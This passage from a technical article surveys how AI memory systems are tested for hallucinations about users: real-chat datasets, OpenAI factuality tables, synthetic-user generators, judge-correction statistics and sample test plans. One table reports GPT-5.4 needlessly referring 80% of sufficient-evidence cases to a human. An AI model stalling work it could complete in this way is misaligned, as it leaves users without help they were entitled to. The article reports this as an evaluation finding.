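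REALTALK does not measure hallucination. None of its three question types requires the assistant to decline to answer, and the assistant can score higher on the common-sense questions by going beyond the conversation. To measure hallucination, REALTALK would need unanswerable questions, which annotators could write for the existing conversations.

### Hallucinations in chats from 2023

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) counts hallucinations in real chats. Its test, AuthenHallu, consists of 400 dialogues from a public collection of a million conversations that people had with language models between April and August 2023. Each dialogue has two exchanges, making 800 in total. Three annotators labeled the first half of the dialogues, and one of them labeled the rest.

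They found hallucinations in 251 exchanges, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and for those about dates and times. These models are now more than three years old, so the figure says little about current assistants. It also covers more than the word "hallucination" does in a memory test:

- **Conflicts with known facts:** 157 exchanges, or 19.6% of the 800.
- **Conflicts with the request:** 85 exchanges. In one, a user asked how to make a drug and the model described the drug instead.
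- **Conflicts within the conversation:** 9 exchanges, or 1.1%. The paper's example is an algebra solution that contradicts itself.

The last group is the closest to misremembering what a user said, but 1.1% is not an estimate of how often the models did that. Ren and colleagues dropped the dialogues, about 26% of the original collection, in which names and other personal details had been blanked out. They also removed topics that mainly involved stories or computer code, and kept only dialogues with exactly two exchanges. The remaining dialogues were mostly short questions about the world, in which the assistant had little opportunity to make mistakes about the user.

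The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.591 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). People can disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination when nobody wrote the answer key in advance.

Detection was also hard for automatic judges. The best of the six models that Ren and colleagues tried, Qwen-3-32B, detected 64.5% of the hallucinations, and 63.3% of the exchanges it flagged contained one. The judges that did much better on LoCoMo and LongMemEval had a reference answer to compare with. Real chats don't come with reference answers, so a developer who moves to them from a synthetic test has to validate the judge again.

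### Error rates on user traffic

Developers can see far more conversations than outside researchers can. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the August 2025 GPT-5 system card (a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks), gives error rates for four models. The card describes GPT-5 as a fast main model for most questions and a slower "thinking" model for harder ones.

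| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first two columns measure different things. GPT-4o made about one incorrect claim and 6.8 correct ones per response, yet only a fifth of its responses contained a major error. Either most of its mistakes were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses. The last column helps show whether a model lowered its error rate per response just by saying less. GPT-5 Thinking made slightly fewer correct claims per response than o3, but the difference is far too small to explain the drop in the share of responses with major errors from 22.0% to 4.8%.

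The later card for GPT-5.2 has the newest comparable figures. According to Aigazine, OpenAI used thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access looked for errors.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tables. Its share of incorrect claims is four times lower in the second, but its share of responses with a major error is higher. A change in the prompts, the grader or the way it split responses into claims could have caused this. The figures can therefore be compared within a card but not between cards, and comparing 4.5% in one with 0.8% in the other would greatly overstate the progress.

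An advantage of these measurements is that the prompts resemble what people actually ask. But a grader with web access can only check public facts, such as when a film came out, and can't check whether the user has a daughter. OpenAI also removed identifying details from the prompts. To measure hallucinations about users, a developer would have to give the grader the user's profile record and past conversations, and ask it whether these support each claim the reply makes about the user.

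Test cases taken from real conversations do not always show how often errors occur in real use. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes a set of "Production Benchmarks" for disallowed content. It chose cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Similarly, a test set built from users' complaints about invented memories would greatly overstate how often the problem occurs, though it would be very useful for checking a fix.

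### Truth, privacy and the number of people

Annotators can't always tell whether a real conversation supports a claim about the user. Suppose a user who has been stuck in traffic in Leeds writes "finally out of Leeds, never again", and the memory system stores that she has moved house. An annotator might agree with the system. Only the user knows what she meant, whereas the tester knows what an invented user's message was supposed to mean.

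None of the four research groups asked the users to settle such questions. The REALTALK participants would have been the easiest to ask, since the researchers had recruited them, but other people wrote the questions and answers. Users could also have identified statements that were true but that the assistant had no grounds for. An outsider can easily mistake these for something the user said.

Asking people about their own chats is hard because the most useful conversations are often the most private. All ten people in RealCompanion consented to the release of their conversations, which include details about their health, families and emotional distress. A committee at the company operating the app approved the release, and no independent ethics board reviewed it. The conversations also mention friends and relatives. The terms of use forbid identifying or targeting them, but someone who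 knows the story may still recognize a person whose name has been changed.

Stronger privacy protection tends to remove the material that a memory test needs. AuthenHallu discarded every dialogue with a redacted detail, and the rewriting in RealCompanion introduced errors into the questions. People who agree to publish months of private conversation may also differ from those who refuse, for instance by having less to hide.

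These costs help explain why the longest records cover so few people. If one user in ten regularly role-plays with an assistant, a random sample of ten users has a 35% chance of including none. AlpsBench is large enough to include many such users, but a single dialogue seldom shows how a false detail spreads through months of stored memories. Developers have long histories from many users, but they can't publish the conversations, so outsiders can't check the error rates they report.

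## How larger and more realistic test sets are built

Few people will publish months of private chats, so developers who want a bigger test usually try to invent more realistic users. The Maren Tolliver test is limited because her husband has no record of his own, nothing in her life changes, and its ten questions cover very little of what an assistant could get wrong.

### Building the household first

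A program that fills in each field separately may give a woman a husband whose own record lists him as single. ProfileFoundry, the generator by Selvam and Ghosh, avoids this by first choosing a type of household, such as a couple or a single parent with an adult child, which determines who the members are and how they are related. It then picks each person's age, which limits their education (nobody under 25 has a doctorate). Education affects the job, and the job limits the salary. Finally, ProfileFoundry works backwards from the finished profile to create earlier addresses, jobs and marriages, so the last job in the history is always the current one.

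If ProfileFoundry had created Maren, her husband Tomas would have a matching record with the same address. Her daughter Edie would not exist, because the program creates only adults.

The released set covers eight countries and has 100,000 people, 40,338 households and 709,228 dated events. Selvam and Ghosh ran their full set of checks on the 90,000 people from the five countries with the best reference statistics. All of them passed every consistency check. To check the population as a whole, Selvam and Ghosh compared the shares of people by age and sex, education and marital status with public statistics, and recorded the largest gap for each. They wanted these gaps to average no more than 7 percentage points per country, but the averages were between 7.4 and 8.9 points.

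The perfect consistency score shows that the program follows its own rules but, as Selvam and Ghosh point out, not that those rules are realistic. They also did not compare their household-first method with a simpler one. ProfileFoundry produces only records, so a developer still needs a language model to write the conversations, which can introduce new contradictions.

A pilot called MatchDesk shows that linked records are already useful for testing unsupported claims. Three models had to either decide whether two records described the same person or refer the case to a human. Selvam and Ghosh could delete parts of a person's history until the remaining evidence was not enough to decide, and still know the right answer.

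| Model | Unsupported matches when evidence was insufficient (160 cases) | Needless referrals when evidence was sufficient (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.5% | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.6% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38.1% | 0% |

With complete records, all three models were right at least 95% of the time, so an ordinary test would not have shown these differences. A developer can create unanswerable questions the same way, by taking answerable ones and deleting the messages that contain the answers.

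### Lives that change

*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows ten invented people through 15 months as they change jobs and take up or drop hobbies. Each profile consists of attributes (such as a job or gym membership), habits and preferences. For each quarter, the generator describes the person's circumstances, including the season and any major events, then makes a few changes to the profile, each with a stated cause. In one case, a New Year effort to relieve back pain leads a user to buy home gym equipment, start a strength routine three times a week, and come to prefer structured workouts.

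The assistant has to work out the profile from 17,715 logged actions in 16 simulated apps. For example, one user's new professional certification shows up in Gmail, LinkedIn and WhatsApp over two months. The apps save the results of earlier actions, so an item placed in a shopping cart stays there until the user checks out.

At the end of each quarter, the assistant must describe the user as they are now and use that knowledge in tasks such as setting a search filter. There are 3,634 problems in all. Repeating the test every quarter revealed failures that a single test would have missed. For example, the memory system A-Mem scored 89% on newly changed preferences at the second checkpoint but only 39% at the fifth. Xie and colleagues suggest that A-Mem merges new statements into old notes, which gradually blurs the difference between them.

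Checking such long histories is hard because any event may contradict any other. An average user has 1,772 events, which makes nearly 1.6 million pairs to compare. In a pilot, checking by hand took more than five hours per user, so Xie and colleagues used a language model to look for common faults and had people review only the doubtful cases. They also checked 190 of the 1,790 event chains (short series of related actions) by hand. The events followed from the user's stated purpose in 97% of these chains and fitted the change in the profile in 98%. This is good evidence that individual chains make sense, but it can't rule out contradictions between chains.

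DynamicMem is less suited to measuring hallucination. It scores only whether the assistant recovered the right fact, so naming a gym the user never joined scores no worse than leaving the answer blank. The users are also too consistent, because every action they take reflects their own profile. Real people buy presents, look things up for friends and pretend to be someone else, all of which can lead an assistant to a false conclusion. With only ten users, the 3,634 problems provide about as much information as 50 independent questions if the correlation between questions about the same user is 0.2.

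### Enough questions of every kind

ConvoMem, by Pakhomov and colleagues, addresses the shortage of questions in particular categories. Of its 75,336 questions, 14,910 test abstention, compared with 30 in LongMemEval. Other categories cover facts that have changed, things the assistant said earlier, and circumstances the user shouldn't have to repeat. For example, if a user has mentioned a broken ankle, the assistant should not suggest a weekend hike.

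To keep the questions varied, a language model writes 50 to 100 scenarios for one invented person in a single request, so that it can see what it has already used. It then turns each scenario into a question and the messages needed to answer it, and places those messages in conversations of 80 to 120 messages. The same process also produces the irrelevant conversations. LongMemEval took its irrelevant conversations from other datasets, and Pakhomov and colleagues warn that a memory system could then learn to recognize the relevant ones by their style.

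Several small models then try each question. They must answer it correctly at least twice in a row when they have the relevant conversations, and fail when they don't. If a question depends on several messages, it must become unanswerable when any one of them is missing. Fewer than 5% of the generated examples pass every check.

Such strict filtering removes many faulty questions, but it probably also makes the abstention questions too easy. The models pass these only by declining to answer, so the filter is likely to remove questions that lead them to guess, which are the kind a hallucination test needs. In one published example, the user has said that John works in marketing, and the question asks for John's phone number, which few models would invent. A question about Maren's asthma medicine is more likely to draw a guess, and the filter might have removed it.

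The invented people are also less varied than you would expect from the number of questions. They all have business roles, such as financial analyst or sales executive, so a developer of a companion app would learn little from them about the app's users.

Rathi and colleagues use a similar check for DolphinBench. An agent must complete each task twice when it has the relevant messages and fail twice when it doesn't. Two failures are weak evidence that a task can't be guessed, since an agent with a 30% chance of guessing right would still fail both times in about half of cases. But the tasks are more natural than direct questions. In one, the user once mentioned going to Blue Bottle when out early, and later writes, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." The agent has to realize that it needs to remember a café, because the request doesn't mention one.

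Large tests can be expensive to run. A full run of DolphinBench's 600 tasks cost between $61 and $1,831, depending mainly on the agent and the model. Pakhomov and colleagues say that a full evaluation on ConvoMem can cost hundreds of dollars, and that stopping early saves 40% to 60%. One of their signals for stopping is a steady fall in accuracy as the history grows. Stopping when the expected pattern appears makes that pattern look more regular than it is, so it is safer to fix the number of questions in advance.

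### What a plausibility score of 99.5% means

Large synthetic sets often come with a quality score. For PerMem-Bench, In and colleagues generated profiles of how 100 invented people would use an AI assistant, and asked two evaluators whether each profile was plausible. The average approval rate was 99.5%, equivalent to one rejection in 200 verdicts. The planned life events scored 100%, and a sample of 100 conversations scored 98.4%.

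One evaluator was a PhD student who co-wrote the paper, and the other was Claude Opus 4.6. Each gave every profile, which covers up to 20 areas of life, a single yes or no. Opus's instructions allowed a yes if the reasons given were "mostly plausible" and had no major contradictions, so a profile with a few odd entries could still pass. Another Claude model wrote the profiles, and it may have some of the same biases as Opus about what makes a person plausible.

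The scores show that obvious nonsense is rare, but the evaluation included no profiles known to be bad, so it didn't test whether the evaluators would notice subtler faults. The evaluators agreed with each other 99% of the time, but they would also agree if they approved every profile.

Several outside evaluators could provide stronger evidence by judging a mixture of real profiles, ordinary synthetic profiles, and synthetic profiles with deliberate faults, without knowing which was which. A 99% approval rate for the ordinary synthetic profiles would be impressive if the evaluators approved only 20% of the faulty ones, but it would mean very little if they approved 90% of them.

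Even a perfect result would apply only to individual profiles. A set of 100 vegetarian librarians could score 100%, since each of them is plausible. Real users in RealCompanion left most of their demographic slots empty, but an evaluator who sees only complete profiles has no reason to object to their completeness. To find out whether a whole set resembles real users, the developer would have to compare it with real logs, as realsim does for conversations. The comparison could cover how often users mention their families, correct the assistant, or need it to remember anything.

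For PerMem-Bench, In and colleagues compared their list of 20 subjects with reports on how people use ChatGPT. They also tried to stop the simulated users from announcing everything about themselves. The simulator receives personal traits as background and undecided matters as open questions, so that facts come up naturally. But another model tracks which facts have come up and prompts the simulator to reveal the rest. Real users don't get these prompts, and they often never mention the fact that would have helped.

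Filtering for plausibility can also make a test too easy. The filter used by In and colleagues removed a subject from a user's profile if either of two other models flagged its details as implausible. Real people's details are often a little implausible, and a test that excludes them can't show whether an assistant makes wrong assumptions about unusual users.

### Correcting many automatic marks with a few human ones

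Nobody wants to mark thousands of answers by hand, but an automatic judge makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large number of automatic marks with a small number of human ones. For a hallucination test, their estimate is:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the unchecked answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the checked answers

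A mark is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The second term measures the judge's average error, and adding it to the first term removes that error.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, and people check a random 200 of them. The judge flags 80 of the other 800, or 10%. The marks on the 200 checked answers are as follows.

| | Human: hallucination | Human: no hallucination |
|---|---|---|
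| Judge: hallucination | 16 | 8 |
| Judge: no hallucination | 2 | 174 |

The judge flagged 24 of these answers and the people found 18 hallucinations, so the average difference is (18 − 24)/200, or −3%. The estimated hallucination rate is 10% − 3% = 7%.

The margin of error has one part for each term:

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the judge's marks / 800)

The variances are 0.0491 and 0.09, which give a margin of 3.7 points. The 200 human marks alone would give a rate of 9% with a margin of 4.0 points. The 800 automatic marks add very little precision because the judge disagrees with people too often for such a rare outcome.

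A later version of the method gives the judge less weight by multiplying every automatic mark by λ, which was 1 in the calculation above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. With λ = 0.5, the automatic marks contribute 5% instead of 10%. The average difference on the checked answers becomes (18 − 12)/200, or 3%, so the estimate is 5% + 3% = 8%.

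| Method | Estimated rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 800 answers | 10% | 2.1 points, ignoring the judge's errors |
| People alone, 200 answers | 9% | 4.0 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 6.6% | 4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 7% | 3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.5 | 8% | 2.9 points |

The last method is as precise as about 370 human marks alone. The third row uses the formula for correcting for a judge's known error rates, and here it does worse than ignoring the judge. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate always varies less than the estimate from that formula. They also proved that, for yes-or-no marks, no standard method can beat the prediction-powered estimate with the best λ.

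These results require the checked answers to come from the same population as the rest, so checking only those the judge flagged would spoil the estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most such methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people mark next. The margins above also rely on the bell curve, so they become unreliable if people check only a few dozen answers. If they checked 20 and happened to agree with the judge on all of them, the formula would treat the judge as perfect.

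The method corrects only the judge's errors. If all 1,000 answers concern invented users, the 8% is an estimate of the rate people would have found by marking every answer, and the rate for real users could be very different. A company that is allowed to run its judge on real conversations can use the same formula to estimate the rate in real use, with people checking a few hundred answers chosen at random. This is probably the most valuable use of the method, provided the people checking can tell what is true of the user.

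### What 445 benchmark papers did

Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers design tests of language models in general. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and then 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each. In 46 cases, two experts reviewed the same paper, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), so the review's percentages are approximate.

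The review found that few benchmarks choose their questions in a way that supports general conclusions. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, in which researchers define a range of possible questions and draw from it by chance. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get, was the only method in 12.3% and one of several in a further 27.0%, although elsewhere the paper seems to give 27.0% as the total. Few of the papers used statistical tests. Without random sampling, even a correct confidence interval has no clear meaning, because it isn't obvious which larger set of questions it describes.

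The paper ends with a checklist in eight parts. The right-hand column applies it to a test of what assistants claim about their users.

| Recommendation | For a test with synthetic users |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | State what counts as a hallucination, and score wrong answers, invented answers and over-inference separately |
| Measure only that | Check that a strict answer format or a missing search result isn't causing the failures |
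| Choose representative questions | Describe the users and requests the questions should represent, and sample from them |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If using LoCoMo, report its known faulty answers |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some people and questions private |
| Use statistics to compare models | Justify the number of questions and report intervals |
| Analyze the errors | Read the failures and sort them by cause |
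| Justify the test's validity | Explain why a good score should mean fewer invented facts in real use |

The checklist reflects the judgment of experts who had read many benchmark papers, but Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that follow it predict real performance better. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish outside conferences, as well as the many memory tests that appeared in 2025 and 2026.

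### A plan for 1,000 questions

A developer who can include 1,000 questions first has to decide how many people to invent. If the correlation between questions about the same person is 0.2, asking 50 questions about each of 20 people would give about as much information as 93 independent questions, compared with about 556 for asking five questions about each of 200 people.

Adding people means generating and processing more conversations, but the conversations can be shorter. The static version of PerMem-Bench has 20 users with an average of 314,000 tokens each, or 6.3 million in total. For about the same amount of text, the developer could have 180 people with 20,000 tokens each and 20 people with 150,000. Pakhomov and colleagues estimate that an hour of chat a day produces about 100,000 tokens in four weeks, so the longer histories would represent about six weeks of heavy use. The developer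 could use them to check whether errors increase as the history grows.

| Part of the plan | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 200 | Different ages, jobs and ways of writing, with most of their profile fields empty |
| Questions per person | 5 | 1,000 in total |
| Answerable | 400 | For each person, one plainly stated fact and one that has changed or was only implied |
| Unanswerable | 400 | For each person, one missing fact and one false premise |
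| No memory needed | 200 | Ordinary requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a dinner |
| Checked by people | 200 | One answer per person, chosen at random and marked by two people |
| Held back | 50 people | Nobody looks at their results until the final test |
| Real replies | 200 | Two each from 100 users who agree to take part |

Two people should also check the whole answer key. At a minute per entry, this would take about 33 hours of their combined time, and marking the 200 answers would take another seven. That time is well spent if it prevents publishing a result that depends on dozens of wrong answers in the key.

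Unanswerable questions make up 40% of the plan because 30 or so would be too few to measure how often the assistant invents things. They are surely less common than that in real use, so the developer should not report the average over all 1,000 questions as the rate users will experience. To estimate that rate, the developer needs to weight each kind of question by how often it occurs in real use. The shares of real messages in this example are illustrative, though the 4% is close to what Behnam and colleagues found in RealCompanion.

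| Kind of request | Hallucinations in the test | Rate | Share of real messages | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 20 of 400 | 5% | 4% | 0.20% |
| Unanswerable | 48 of 400 | 12% | 1% | 0.12% |
| No memory needed | 2 of 200 | 1% | 95% | 0.95% |
| All | 70 of 1,000 | 7% | 100% | 1.27% |

The unweighted rate of 7% is more than five times the weighted one. The weighted rate is very uncertain, because three-quarters of it comes from two errors. The exact 95% interval for two errors out of 200 is 0.1% to 3.6%, which alone would put the overall rate anywhere between 0.4% and 3.7%. A developer who mainly wants the overall rate should include many more ordinary requests, but one who wants to know whether the assistant admits when it doesn't know something should keep the 400 unanswerable questions.

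To check these results against real replies, the developer draws two recent replies at random for each of the 100 volunteers and asks the volunteers to mark every claim about themselves that they never gave the assistant reason to make. The volunteers do the marking because outsiders often can't tell what a user meant. Two hundred replies are too few to measure a rate near 1%, but they could reveal a serious mismatch. If 12 of the 200 contained a hallucination, the interval would run from about 3% to 10%, or somewhat wider after allowing for two replies per person. The developer would then have good reason to distrust the 1.27% estimate and look for what the synthetic users were missing. Volunteers may differ from other users, so even this sample isn't perfectly representative.

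The published report should include:

- the number of people, and the number of hallucinations and questions of each kind
- the share of answerable questions the assistant got right
- intervals that treat each person's questions as a group
- the system prompt, the versions of the assistant and the judge, and the judge's instructions
- the table of agreements and disagreements between the judge and the people
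- the weights, where they came from, and the rate without them
- the results for the real replies, separately from the synthetic ones

### A plan for 50 questions

A team that can ask only 50 questions should ask each one about a different person. Fifty questions about Maren would provide less information than five independent ones if the correlation is 0.2. ProfileFoundry can supply 50 people for free. The team can delete most of the fields in each record, write a short chat that mentions two or three of the remaining ones, and ask one question.

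A sensible mix would be 30 unanswerable questions, 10 answerable ones and 10 ordinary requests. If the assistant correctly refuses all 30 unanswerable questions, the upper bound on its invention rate would be 9.5%. The 10 answerable questions are enough to expose an assistant that declines nearly everything. For the ordinary requests, team members can copy messages they have actually sent to an assistant, typos included, after changing any private details. This takes little effort and makes the test somewhat more realistic, although the team's writing habits may not be typical.

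Two people working separately can each mark all 50 answers in under an hour, so the test doesn't need an automatic judge or a correction formula.

The team can run the same 50 questions before and after each change to the assistant. If it keeps adjusting the assistant to pass them, it will need 50 new questions to get another unbiased estimate. It should report the result as a count, such as "2 invented answers to 30 unanswerable questions", with the exact interval of 0.8% to 22%.
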